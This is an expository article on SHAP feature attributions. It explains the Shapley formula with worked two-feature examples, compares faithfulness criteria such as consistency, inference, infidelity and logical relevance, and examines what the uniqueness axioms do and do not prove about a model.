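# Whether SHAP explanations can be proven to reflect what a model does

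## What a SHAP value is and how it is computed

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. The formula comes from game theory, where it is used to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the participants.

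A model here means a trained, fixed function f. It turns an input, a list of feature values such as a person's age, sex and income, into a number such as a price, a score or a probability. The definition of SHAP does not depend on the internal structure of f, which may be a short formula or a large neural network. The instance is the input x whose prediction f(x) we want to understand.

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates the task with an adult woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The prior probability of survival was 32 percent, but a simple statistical model predicts 67 percent for her. In the paper's explanation, her sex raises the prediction, while her third-class ticket lowers it and her being an adult lowers it very slightly. SHAP divides a similar gap, f(x) minus the model's average prediction,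 among the input features.

A list of numbers like this, one per feature, is called an attribution. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution, the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into contributions, from explanation more broadly, which also includes examples, rules and concepts.

### Coalitions and what they are worth

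Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far the prediction moves can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression (1 OR 1), which equals 1. If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1 because of the other value, so neither appears to matter. The chance of a 1 drops to 3/4 only when both are hidden. To fix this, they consider every combination of hidden and visible features, which gives each value a share of 1/8, half of the 1/4 drop.

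A coalition is a set S of features that keep the instance's values while the rest are treated as missing. A model with M features has 2^M coalitions, including the empty one and the full one.

Most models cannot run with missing features, so SHAP implementations usually fill them in with values from a baseline distribution, typically the training data, run the model on many such completed inputs, and average the outputs. The value function v(S) assigns this average to each coalition S. v(none) is the average prediction, and v(all) is f(x) because there are no features to fill in. SHAP therefore divides v(all) − v(none) among the features.

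The marginal value function draws the missing values without regard to the fixed ones, while the conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the fixed values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent.

### The Shapley formula

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined a player's value as the average amount the player adds on joining those already present, when the players arrive in random order. In one of his examples, one person owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. The left-glove owner adds nothing when arriving first and a dollar when arriving second or third, so that player's value is 2/3 of a dollar. Each right-glove owner adds a dollar in only one of the six possible orders, when the left-glove owner arrives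 first and that right-glove owner second, so each one's value is 1/6 of a dollar. The three values add up to one dollar.

To explain a prediction, one puts features in place of the players and the model's output in place of the money, as Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, describe. The SHAP value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

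where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i joins S.

The first bracket is the probability that, when all M features are put in a random order, the features ahead of i are exactly those in S. The features ahead of i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those behind it in (M − |S| − 1)! ways, so |S|!(M − |S| − 1)! of the M! possible orders qualify. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each coalition of one has 1/6, and the coalition of two has 1/3. Each coalition size has the same total weight, but there are more medium-sized coalitions, so each of those gets less weight than a very small or very large one.

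In any one order, the features move the average output step by step from v(none) to v(all), so their steps sum to v(all) − v(none). The SHAP values average these steps over all orders, so they have the same sum. This property, called completeness (also efficiency or local accuracy), is one of the axioms from which Shapley derived the formula.

### An example with two features

In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) use a model small enough to work through by hand. It has two features, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, and all four possible inputs are equally likely.

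| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The instance is (1,1), for which the model returns 1.

With neither feature fixed, the output averages 3/4, so v(none) = 3/4. Fixing feature 1 at its value of 1 leaves only the first two rows, which both have output 1, so v({1}) = 1. Fixing feature 2 instead leaves the first and third rows, whose outputs of 1 and 3/2 average to 5/4, so v({2}) = 5/4. With both fixed, v({1,2}) = 1. Because the two features are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions give the same four numbers.

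Two features can arrive in only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Step due to feature 1 | Step due to feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/4 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 1/4. The sum is 1/4, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average of 3/4.

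Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that a second recipe always gives the same values, and it makes the zero here easier to follow. Fixing feature 1 alone raises the average output by 1/4, and fixing feature 2 alone raises it by 1/2. Fixing both raises it by only 1/4, which is 1/2 less than the sum of the separate effects. This shortfall is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other. The recipe splits every interaction equally among the features involved, so each gets −1/4 here. Feature 1 ends with 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and feature 2 with 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

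### From game theory to software

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to solve a problem within game theory. The theory assumes that players can put a value on any prospect, including having to play a game, so it needed a way to determine what a game is worth to each player. Three axioms were enough to determine the answer. The paper also adopted some assumptions from earlier work: that payoffs are transferable between players, that the players cooperate, and that the worth of each coalition adequately describes the game. Applying the formula to a model carries over the last assumption, because the formula takes only the values v(S) as input and f affects the result only through them.

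Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions. An earlier version of their method retrained the classifier on every subset of the features. In 2010 they kept the classifier unchanged and averaged its predictions over all possible values of the missing features, weighted equally, as in the example above.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, at the University of Washington, built on this work. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they used the term "expectation Shapley values". They introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), where they pointed out that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a sum with one term per feature. They argued that, given a choice of how to treat missing features, the Shapley values are the only explanation of this form with a certain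 set of desirable properties.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) also appealed to intuition in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They showed 34 people a small model of disease risk in which a fever and a cough together raise the risk from an average of 20 to 80, while either symptom alone has no such effect. Asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, the participants most often chose an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. This was an easy case because the two symptoms have the same effect in the model. The researchers did not ask about an unequal interaction like the one in the two-feature example.

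SHAP is also the name of a software library. According to its documentation, the library's main interface takes a model and a "masker", which hides features and fills in values for them. A program can go through every coalition when there are only a few features, but the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so the library mostly estimates SHAP values for larger inputs.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling procedure estimates the value of feature i by first drawing a random order of the features and a random input r. It then builds two artificial inputs, both of which take the features before i in that order from the instance and the features after i from r. Feature i comes from the instance in the first input and from r in the second. The program runs the model on both and subtracts the second output from the first. The average of many such differences approaches the SHAP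 value. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead runs the model on a range of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

For some kinds of model, SHAP values can be computed without listing every coalition. If f is linear and the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For decision trees, which send an input through a series of yes/no splits to a final number, Lundberg and colleagues developed an exact algorithm called Tree SHAP. When a split uses a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of the training data that went each way. It handles all coalitions at once by counting how many of each size reach each end point.

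To rank features for the model as a whole, people commonly compute SHAP values for many instances and average the absolute values for each feature, as the documentation of SHAP's *bar plot* describes. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets 0, 1/2, 0 and −1/2 on the inputs (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), and feature 2 gets 1/4, −1/4, 3/4 and −3/4. The average absolute values are 1/4 for feature 1 and 1/2 for feature 2, so feature 2 ranks first. If the signs were kept, both averages would be zero.

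### What a proof could be about

A person who calls SHAP explanations mathematically proven could mean several things, and it is worth keeping three of them apart.

The claim may be about the formula. Shapley's theorem establishes that, given the four values v(none), v({1}), v({2}) and v({1,2}), 0 and 1/4 is the only division that meets his axioms. This is a result about games, and it holds for any model and any training data. Sarpong and Commey describe such statements as theorems about a method, as opposed to hypotheses about a particular dataset.

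The claim may instead be that the two values a program printed are the formula's values for this model, this instance and this baseline distribution. A sampler that happened to draw only the order "1, then 2" would return 1/4 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, even if it computed every average perfectly. Those values are wrong, but they still add up to 1/4, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake.

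Most people who look at a SHAP plot, however, want to know how the model behaves. When they see that feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 has 1/4, they want to infer something about f, such as what it would return if feature 1 were different, or which feature the prediction depends on. Shapley's theorem shows how the value function determines the two numbers. A proof that readers can use those numbers to draw conclusions about f also has to state what counts as getting the model right.

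Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated these claims as one in 2010. They concluded that the method's theoretical properties guarantee that its contributions "will reveal the influence of feature values", no matter what the classifier has learned. But they had proved only that the contributions are the Shapley values of a particular game, and that their sampling procedure converges to those values.

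## What it would mean for an attribution to reflect a model

Researchers usually define an explanation's faithfulness loosely, as how accurately it represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this definition is incomplete because an attribution is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. A reader can take it as a prediction of how the output changes when each feature changes, or only as a ranking of the features, and it may be accurate on one reading but wrong on the other.

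More exact criteria exist, and they disagree even about very small models. Comparing the two-feature model f above with a second model, g, shows this. The output of g depends only on feature 2.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

All four inputs are equally likely. Both models return 1 on the instance (1,1) and 3/4 on average. In g, fixing feature 1 at 1 leaves the average at 3/4, and fixing feature 2 at 1 raises it to 1, so the SHAP values at (1,1) are 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. These are also the SHAP values of f.

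### Accounting

The accounting criterion, completeness, requires the contributions to add up to the gap to be explained for every model, baseline distribution and instance. SHAP meets this criterion by construction, but hiding one feature at a time can fail it. In f, hiding feature 1 moves the average output from 1 to 5/4, and hiding feature 2 leaves it at 1. The contributions are then −1/4 and 0, which add up to −1/4, while the gap is +1/4.

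Wrong attributions can also add up to the right total, as with the faulty sampler above. For f, even (100, −99.75) does. Some evaluations still grade attributions by how close their sum is to the correct total. Any method that has completeness as an axiom passes such a test trivially, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) treats an explanation as a property of the input that a system gives as the reason for its prediction. In its example, a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Consistency means that other photographs given the same explanation get the same label. Sufficiency means that every photograph containing a zebra gets that label, even if the system gave a different explanation for it, such as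 "contains a baobab tree".

Both are matters of degree. If e(x) is the explanation for x, then

consistency at x = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x)

where x′ comes at random from the inputs that arise in practice. For sufficiency, the condition is instead that e(x) is true of x′. Averaging over x gives a score for the whole system. The model stays fixed and the inputs vary, so the score can change when the same system serves a different population.

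A decision tree meets both criteria perfectly if the explanation is the path of splits that led to the prediction, because all inputs that follow the same path get the same prediction. The gradient, the slope of the output at x, fails consistency. If the output is 2x, the slope is 2 everywhere, so inputs with different predictions get the same explanation.

SHAP provably has perfect consistency. The prediction equals the average prediction plus the sum of the SHAP values, and the average is the same for every instance. Two instances with the same SHAP values must therefore have the same prediction.

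This argument uses only the sum, so a program that always assigned the whole gap to feature 1 and 0 to every other feature would also be perfectly consistent, even for g, which ignores feature 1. Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency equals the accuracy of someone who guesses the prediction from the explanation alone. With SHAP, that person only has to add up the list to recover the output at x, which they usually know already, and they learn nothing about the part each feature played. Sufficiency might reveal more, but Dasgupta and colleagues do not assess it for SHAP, because it is unclear when one instance's list of scores "applies" to another instance.

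Even perfect consistency can be impossible to measure from samples. One estimator compares instances that share an explanation, but exact SHAP values rarely repeat. On six datasets, it estimated SHAP's consistency at between 0 and 0.03, although the true value is 1. Keeping only the sign of each SHAP value raised the estimate to 0.68 on one dataset but only to 0.02 on another. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, sampling provably cannot always determine consistency, because two explainers can give identical explanations on any finite sample, with probability 1, even though one has a consistency of 1 and the other 1/2.

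### Inference

The inference criterion is that a reader can tell from the attribution how the output would respond to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a statistical test. The reader has two hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature near x, for instance that a loan applicant's score rises with income or that it falls. The reader must choose between them using only the attribution, and may randomize the choice.

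Bilodeau and colleagues define specificity as the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the reader keeps that hypothesis. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second hypothesis, that the reader switches to it. A reader who ignores the attribution and flips a fair coin gets 1/2 for each, and any other way of guessing blindly also gives a sum of 1. The attribution helps only if some rule for reading it brings the sum above 1.

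The gradient passes this test perfectly when the question is whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in one feature. SHAP passes if the reader knows that the model is linear and how far the feature is from its average. The reader can then divide the SHAP value by that distance to get the slope, provided the distance is not zero.

SHAP fails for f and g because it gives both models the values 0 and 1/4, even though they respond differently to changes in the features. Changing feature 1 from 1 to 0 raises the output of f from 1 to 3/2 and does not affect g. Changing feature 2 instead does not affect f and lowers the output of g to 1/2. Suppose a reader who sees the SHAP values guesses f with probability p and g otherwise. The reader is right with probability p if the model is f and 1 − p if it is g, and these probabilities sum to 1 for any p. Knowing the prediction and the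 average would not help, since the two models share those as well. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens throughout rich classes of model, a theorem discussed below.

### Agreement with logical relevance

A stricter criterion uses logical guarantees instead of averages. A set of features guarantees the prediction if the model returns the same output on every input that shares the instance's values for those features. The set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set. An attribution meets this criterion if it gives every relevant feature a nonzero value and every irrelevant feature zero.

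In f, fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1. Fixing feature 2 at 1 does not, because f returns 3/2 on (0,1). So feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not, but SHAP gives feature 1 a value of 0 and feature 2 a value of 1/4. In g, fixing feature 2 alone guarantees the prediction, so the same SHAP values agree with relevance.

This criterion concerns one model and one instance, but it covers every possible input, however unlikely. If (0,1) occurred once in a million cases, feature 2 would still guarantee nothing about f's output. SHAP weights inputs by how often they occur, so we should expect it to disagree with this criterion in some cases.

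### Informativeness

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) assumes the reader already knows that the model belongs to some class of functions. The prediction f(x) eliminates every function that gives a different output at x. The explanation then eliminates those that would have had a different explanation. The paper calls an explanation non-trivial if it eliminates at least one function. To be informative, it must also leave a set with lower Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can match random labels. A reader may rule out infinitely many functions and still have a set flexible enough to fit any pattern.

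With two yes/no features one can work out exactly what the reader learns. A model is then just four outputs. The prediction fixes f(1,1) = 1 and leaves three unknown. SHAP values of 0 and 1/4 add two equations:

f(0,1) = f(1,0) + 1/2

f(0,0) = 3/2 − 2 f(1,0)

This leaves one unknown, the output at (1,0). Setting it to 1 gives f, setting it to 1/2 gives g, and any other number gives another model with the same prediction and the same SHAP values. The explanation rules out many models but does not show how the output responds to either feature on its own. The number of unknowns grows quickly as features are added. A model with ten yes/no features has 1,024 outputs, while an explanation has ten numbers.

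Günther and colleagues wanted a criterion that excludes truisms. One of the explainers that Dasgupta and colleagues tested on film reviews highlighted every word. Its consistency and sufficiency are both 1 by definition, but it rules out no function the model might compute, because the reader already had the review. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative in this sense for decision trees in general, but is for shallow ones.

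### Perturbation scores

Researchers who compare explanation methods in practice mostly change the input, run the model again and see whether the result fits the attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an attribution φ as

INFD = E[ ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input, E is the average over such changes, and φ·I is the drop in output that the attribution predicts. To calculate φ·I, we multiply each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and add the results. The second bracket is the actual drop. Lower scores are better.

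If we evaluate f at (1,1) and switch off one feature at random, the SHAP values predict a drop of 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. The actual drops are −1/2 and 0. The squared errors are 1/4 and 1/16, so the infidelity, which is their average, is 5/32. The attributions (−1/2, 0) would have an infidelity of 0. But Yeh and colleagues also proved that Shapley values computed against an all-zero baseline have the lowest possible infidelity when the evaluator switches off groups of features using Kernel SHAP's weights. Whether these values score best therefore depends on which changes the evaluator picks.

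A deletion curve uses only the ranking of the attributions. The evaluator removes features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and plots the model's output, which should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve.

SHAP ranks feature 2 first for f. Deleting features in that order, by setting them to 0, gives outputs of 1, 1 and −1/2, which average 1/2. The opposite order gives 1, 3/2 and −1/2, which average 2/3. A lower average is better here, so the SHAP ranking does better. It would do worse under a score that measures how much the output changes, in either direction, when the top feature is disturbed, because setting only feature 2 to 0 changes nothing.

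Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes/no features, and three common scores each rank a different attribution for it as best. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's output, so erratic model behaviour does not explain the disagreement.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Drop after deleting the top two features (higher is better) |
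|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

All nine numbers are exact. The scores disagree because they measure different things.

With a real model, the evaluator also has to choose some instances and perturbations and average the results. A good average isn't proof, because the errors can still be large on untested cases. The one exception is when only finitely many perturbations are of interest and a program tries them all. An infidelity of 0 then proves that the attribution predicts the effect of each one for that model and instance.

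Tests that perturb the input are also hard to interpret. Deleting features often produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop only because the input is unfamiliar. One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to delete the top features throughout the data, train a new model and compare its loss of accuracy with the loss after random deletions. But this tests newly trained models, not the one that needed explaining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance and the model to have been trained on inputs perturbed in that way.

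Results can depend on how the test is run. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with what happens when an experimenter changes those features. The correlation for importance was 0.26 in the linear part and 0.28 in the neural-network part. There was no significant correlation for direction in either part. When the experimenters changed the features at every position in the text instead of only the last, the correlation for importance in the neural-network part was no longer significant.

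### Which criterion matters in practice

Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, by comparing the applicant with an approved profile and naming the factors with the largest shares of the difference.

Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley values are 2 for credit history, 2 for credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice listing the top two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named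 in the notice. If the credit-use figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The notice is correct as an accounting but is a poor guide to action. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should list the effects of single changes instead. That list would miss a penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's (1 OR 1) example.

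European law has its own criterion. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the customer received indicated very good credit, while the actual profiling had led to the opposite conclusion. The Court of Justice held that the EU's data protection regulation entitles people in this position to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept information on how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a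 different result, a standard close to the inference criterion. The judgment sets no mathematical test and does not discuss SHAP, but numbers that merely add up to the right total would seem not to meet its requirement.

### Plausibility, truth about the world and stability

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people. Evaluators sometimes test plausibility by checking whether an image explanation highlights the object a person has marked. If the model relies on the background instead, a faithful explanation fails this check and an unfaithful one may pass. Sarpong and Commey describe a better test, in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and then check whether the explanation highlights it.

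A faithful attribution describes the model, which can be wrong about the world. If a model diagnoses disease from a watermark on the X-ray, a faithful attribution gives the watermark a large number. That number is correct about the model but isn't evidence of what causes the disease. Sarpong and Commey list "Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon" among the conclusions that published papers have drawn from attributions without the assumptions needed to support them.

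Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues measure it by the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a distance r. An explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but worthless, and when the model's behaviour changes sharply between two nearby inputs, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply too. But Yeh and colleagues show that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can, under certain conditions, reduce both its instability and its infidelity.

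### Every model, the average model or one model

For any of these criteria, a guarantee can cover every model in a class, most models in a class, or a single model. Completeness holds for every model. A guarantee that a positive SHAP value means the output rises with the feature would also have to hold for every model, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Bilodeau and colleagues use this worst-case standard when they take the lowest probability over all models. They compare it to ordinary statistical tests, which must also control their error rate for every possibility the hypothesis allows.

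An average-case guarantee allows exceptions but requires a probability distribution over models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider one-feature models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose n = 2, the instance is x = 1, and the baseline distribution has an average x of 0 and an average x² of 3/4. With one feature, completeness alone determines the SHAP value, which is f(1) minus the average prediction, or a/4 − 1. This is positive when a is above 4. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 1/2. The SHAP value and the slope therefore have opposite signs when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens for about 31 percent of the models.

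So reading the sign of the SHAP value as the direction of the effect is wrong almost a third of the time in this family. But a reader who knew the family and the baseline could calculate *a* from the SHAP value and never be wrong. The error comes from the usual reading, which doesn't use that knowledge.

A guarantee for one model requires examining that model. The SHAP values 0 and 1/4 give an accurate picture of g but a misleading one of f, so a worst-case theorem does not show that a particular model's explanation is misleading, and a successful check on one model does not carry over to another. If a model has only four possible inputs, someone can run all four. Running every input is infeasible for a large model, but one extra run can answer a narrow question, such as whether this applicant's score would rise if one debt were gone.

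## What the Shapley axioms prove, and what they leave out

The usual argument for SHAP is that only one way of dividing a prediction among the features meets a short list of conditions, or axioms. This uniqueness theorem is correct, and its proof is short enough to give in full.

### The four axioms

The theorem is about games, so it uses only the values v(S) from a model. Only the gain over the empty coalition matters, so let w(S) = v(S) − v(none). With n features there are 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty coalitions, and w can take any value on each. For the two-feature model f at the instance (1,1), the gains are w({1}) = 1/4, w({2}) = 1/2 and w({1,2}) = 1/4.

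A rule takes any game and returns one number per feature. The four axioms restrict which rules are allowed:

- Efficiency: the numbers add up to w(all). This is completeness under its game-theoretic name.
- Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same number.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, coalition by coalition, each feature's number in the new game is the sum of its numbers in the two old ones.

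Shapley's 1953 paper has three axioms because it combines efficiency and the null-player condition in one.

### The proof

The proof breaks a game down into very simple games, called unanimity games. For any non-empty set T of features, the unanimity game on T is worth 1 to a coalition that contains all of T and 0 to any other coalition.

Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. For a single feature, the weight d({i}) is just w({i}). For a larger set, it is whatever the smaller sets inside it have not yet accounted for:

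d(T) = w(T) − Σ d(R), summed over all non-empty sets R that are part of T but smaller than T

The weights are defined so that, for any coalition S, the weights of every T contained in S add up to w(S). Game theorists call these weights Harsanyi dividends. For f, they are d({1}) = 1/4, d({2}) = 1/2 and d({1,2}) = 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/2.

In one piece, the unanimity game on T multiplied by d(T), a feature outside T adds nothing to any coalition, so it gets 0 by the null-player axiom. The features inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal numbers, and by efficiency these add up to d(T). Each feature in T must therefore get d(T)/|T|.

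Additivity puts the pieces back together:

φᵢ = Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i

So at most one rule obeys the axioms. The average over all orders of arrival does obey them. Its numbers add up to w(all), as we saw earlier. A null player's steps are all 0, so its average is 0. If two features are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order also swaps their steps, so their averages are equal. When two games are added, each step is the sum of the matching steps in the two games, so the averages add too.

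The formula with d(T)/|T| is Štrumbelj and Kononenko's second recipe, which splits each interaction equally among its features. Anyone who accepts the four axioms must also accept this equal split.

Dropping any one of the axioms allows other rules. The table applies some of these rules to f and to its twin g, which has an output that depends only on feature 2 and gains of 0, 1/4 and 1/4.

| Rule | Numbers for f | Numbers for g | Axiom it breaks |
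|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0, 1/4 | 0, 1/4 | none |
| Each feature's gain on its own | 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 1/4 | efficiency |
| Steps in the single order "1, then 2" | 1/4, 0 | 0, 1/4 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all features | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/8, 1/8 | null player |
| Equal shares for all features except null players | 1/8, 1/8 | 0, 1/4 | additivity |

The last rule comes from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). Unlike the Shapley value, three of the four alternatives distinguish f from g, but each of them fails to distinguish other pairs of games.

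### Why the theorem needs more than one game

For f alone, the axioms require only that the two attributions add up to 1/4, because neither feature is a null player and the two are not interchangeable. The pair (100, −99.75) meets that requirement. It is excluded because the same attribution rule must also satisfy the axioms for other games.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of v. In a subgame, only some of the features can contribute. For f, the three pieces in the proof are the two one-feature subgames, worth 1/4 and 1/2, and the interaction of −1/2 that remains after subtracting both from the full game.

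The theorem is thus about how rules behave across many games. A SHAP plot shows the output of one rule for one game, and a reader can conclude from the theorem only that any rule obeying the axioms would have produced the same numbers.

### Lundberg and Lee's version

Lundberg and Lee stated the theorem with three properties of their own. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Missingness gives 0 to any feature that the instance lacks, so it has no effect when the instance has a value for every feature. Consistency compares two models. If a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, its number must not be lower in the second.

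Consistency can replace both the null-player axiom and additivity. The economist Peyton Young proved this for games in 1985, calling the property strong monotonicity.

| Shapley's axioms | Young's axioms | Lundberg and Lee's properties |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Efficiency | Local accuracy |
| Symmetry | Symmetry | (left out as redundant) |
| Null player, additivity | Strong monotonicity | Consistency |
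| | | Missingness |

If a feature adds the same amounts to coalitions in two games, consistency applies in both directions, so the feature gets the same number in both. In a game where every coalition is worth 0, symmetry and efficiency give every feature 0. A feature that adds nothing to any coalition in another game (a null player) adds the same amounts as it would here, so it also gets 0.

The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of unanimity pieces in a game. If a feature is absent from some piece, deleting that piece doesn't change what the feature adds, so the game with one fewer piece already determines its attribution. The features that belong to every piece are interchangeable, so they receive equal attributions, and efficiency fixes the amount.

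Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they mistakenly thought that consistency implied it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers the product of three features that are all 1 in the instance but almost always 0 in the data. Adding the features only in the order 1, 2, 3 gives nearly all the credit to feature 3, while the Shapley value gives each feature about a third. Yet the single-order rule has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties.

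Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, found that the original proof fails where it exchanges two features, because that step already requires symmetry. The thesis also shows that the printed formula was wrong, using an example with one missing feature where the formula's values add up to 1 but the gap is 2. It gives a corrected formula and a full proof that restores symmetry as an axiom.

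None of this changes the SHAP values that programs compute, but it means that symmetry needs a separate justification. Aaron Fisher shows in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* that any weighting of the orders of arrival has Lundberg and Lee's properties, and argues that unequal weights can be sensible. In Fisher's example, an analyst puts the probability that a health worker has COVID-19 at 10 percent before seeing any evidence, and at 98 percent after learning that the worker has no cough, a fever and a positive swab test. Averaged over all six orders, the fever adds about 7 percentage points. But people usually check for a fever before they take a swab, and the fever adds 10 points in both orders that end with the swab.

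In a business venture, one can subtract the cost of recruiting each member from the proceeds, and the order of recruitment is then arbitrary. But Fisher points out that one cannot subtract the cost of a test from a probability.

### What each axiom implies about a model

Sundararajan and Najmi stress that the axioms are about the game v, which is a different function from the model f. A property of one need not carry over to the other.

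Efficiency carries over directly, since w(all) is the prediction minus the average prediction.

Under the marginal value function, a feature that the model ignores is a null player, so the null-player axiom gives it a SHAP value of 0. A nonzero SHAP value therefore proves that the model uses the feature. The conditional value function does not support this inference. A SHAP value of 0 does not prove that the model ignores the feature, as feature 1 of f shows. Even a null player can affect the model's output. Suppose a linear model has independent features, its score rises with income, and an applicant's income is exactly average. Fixing the income changes none of the averages, so income is a null player for this applicant.

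Symmetry means that two features get equal numbers if the model treats them alike and they have the same values in the instance and in the baseline data. Unequal numbers therefore prove that the features are not interchangeable in the game, but features that are not interchangeable can also get equal numbers.

Consistency implies that if a feature's SHAP value falls after retraining, while the instance and the baseline distribution stay the same, the feature now adds less to at least one coalition, but the SHAP values don't identify which one.

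These conclusions are sound but weak. None of them covers how much, or in which direction, the output changes when someone changes a feature.

### What n numbers leave out

A game on n features has 2ⁿ − 1 free values, and SHAP returns n numbers. The games whose SHAP values are all 0 form the null space of the Shapley value, which has 2ⁿ − 1 − n dimensions, or 1 for two features and 1,013 for ten. Two games have the same Shapley values exactly when their difference lies in this space. *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (Kleinberg and Weiss, 1985) studies its structure.

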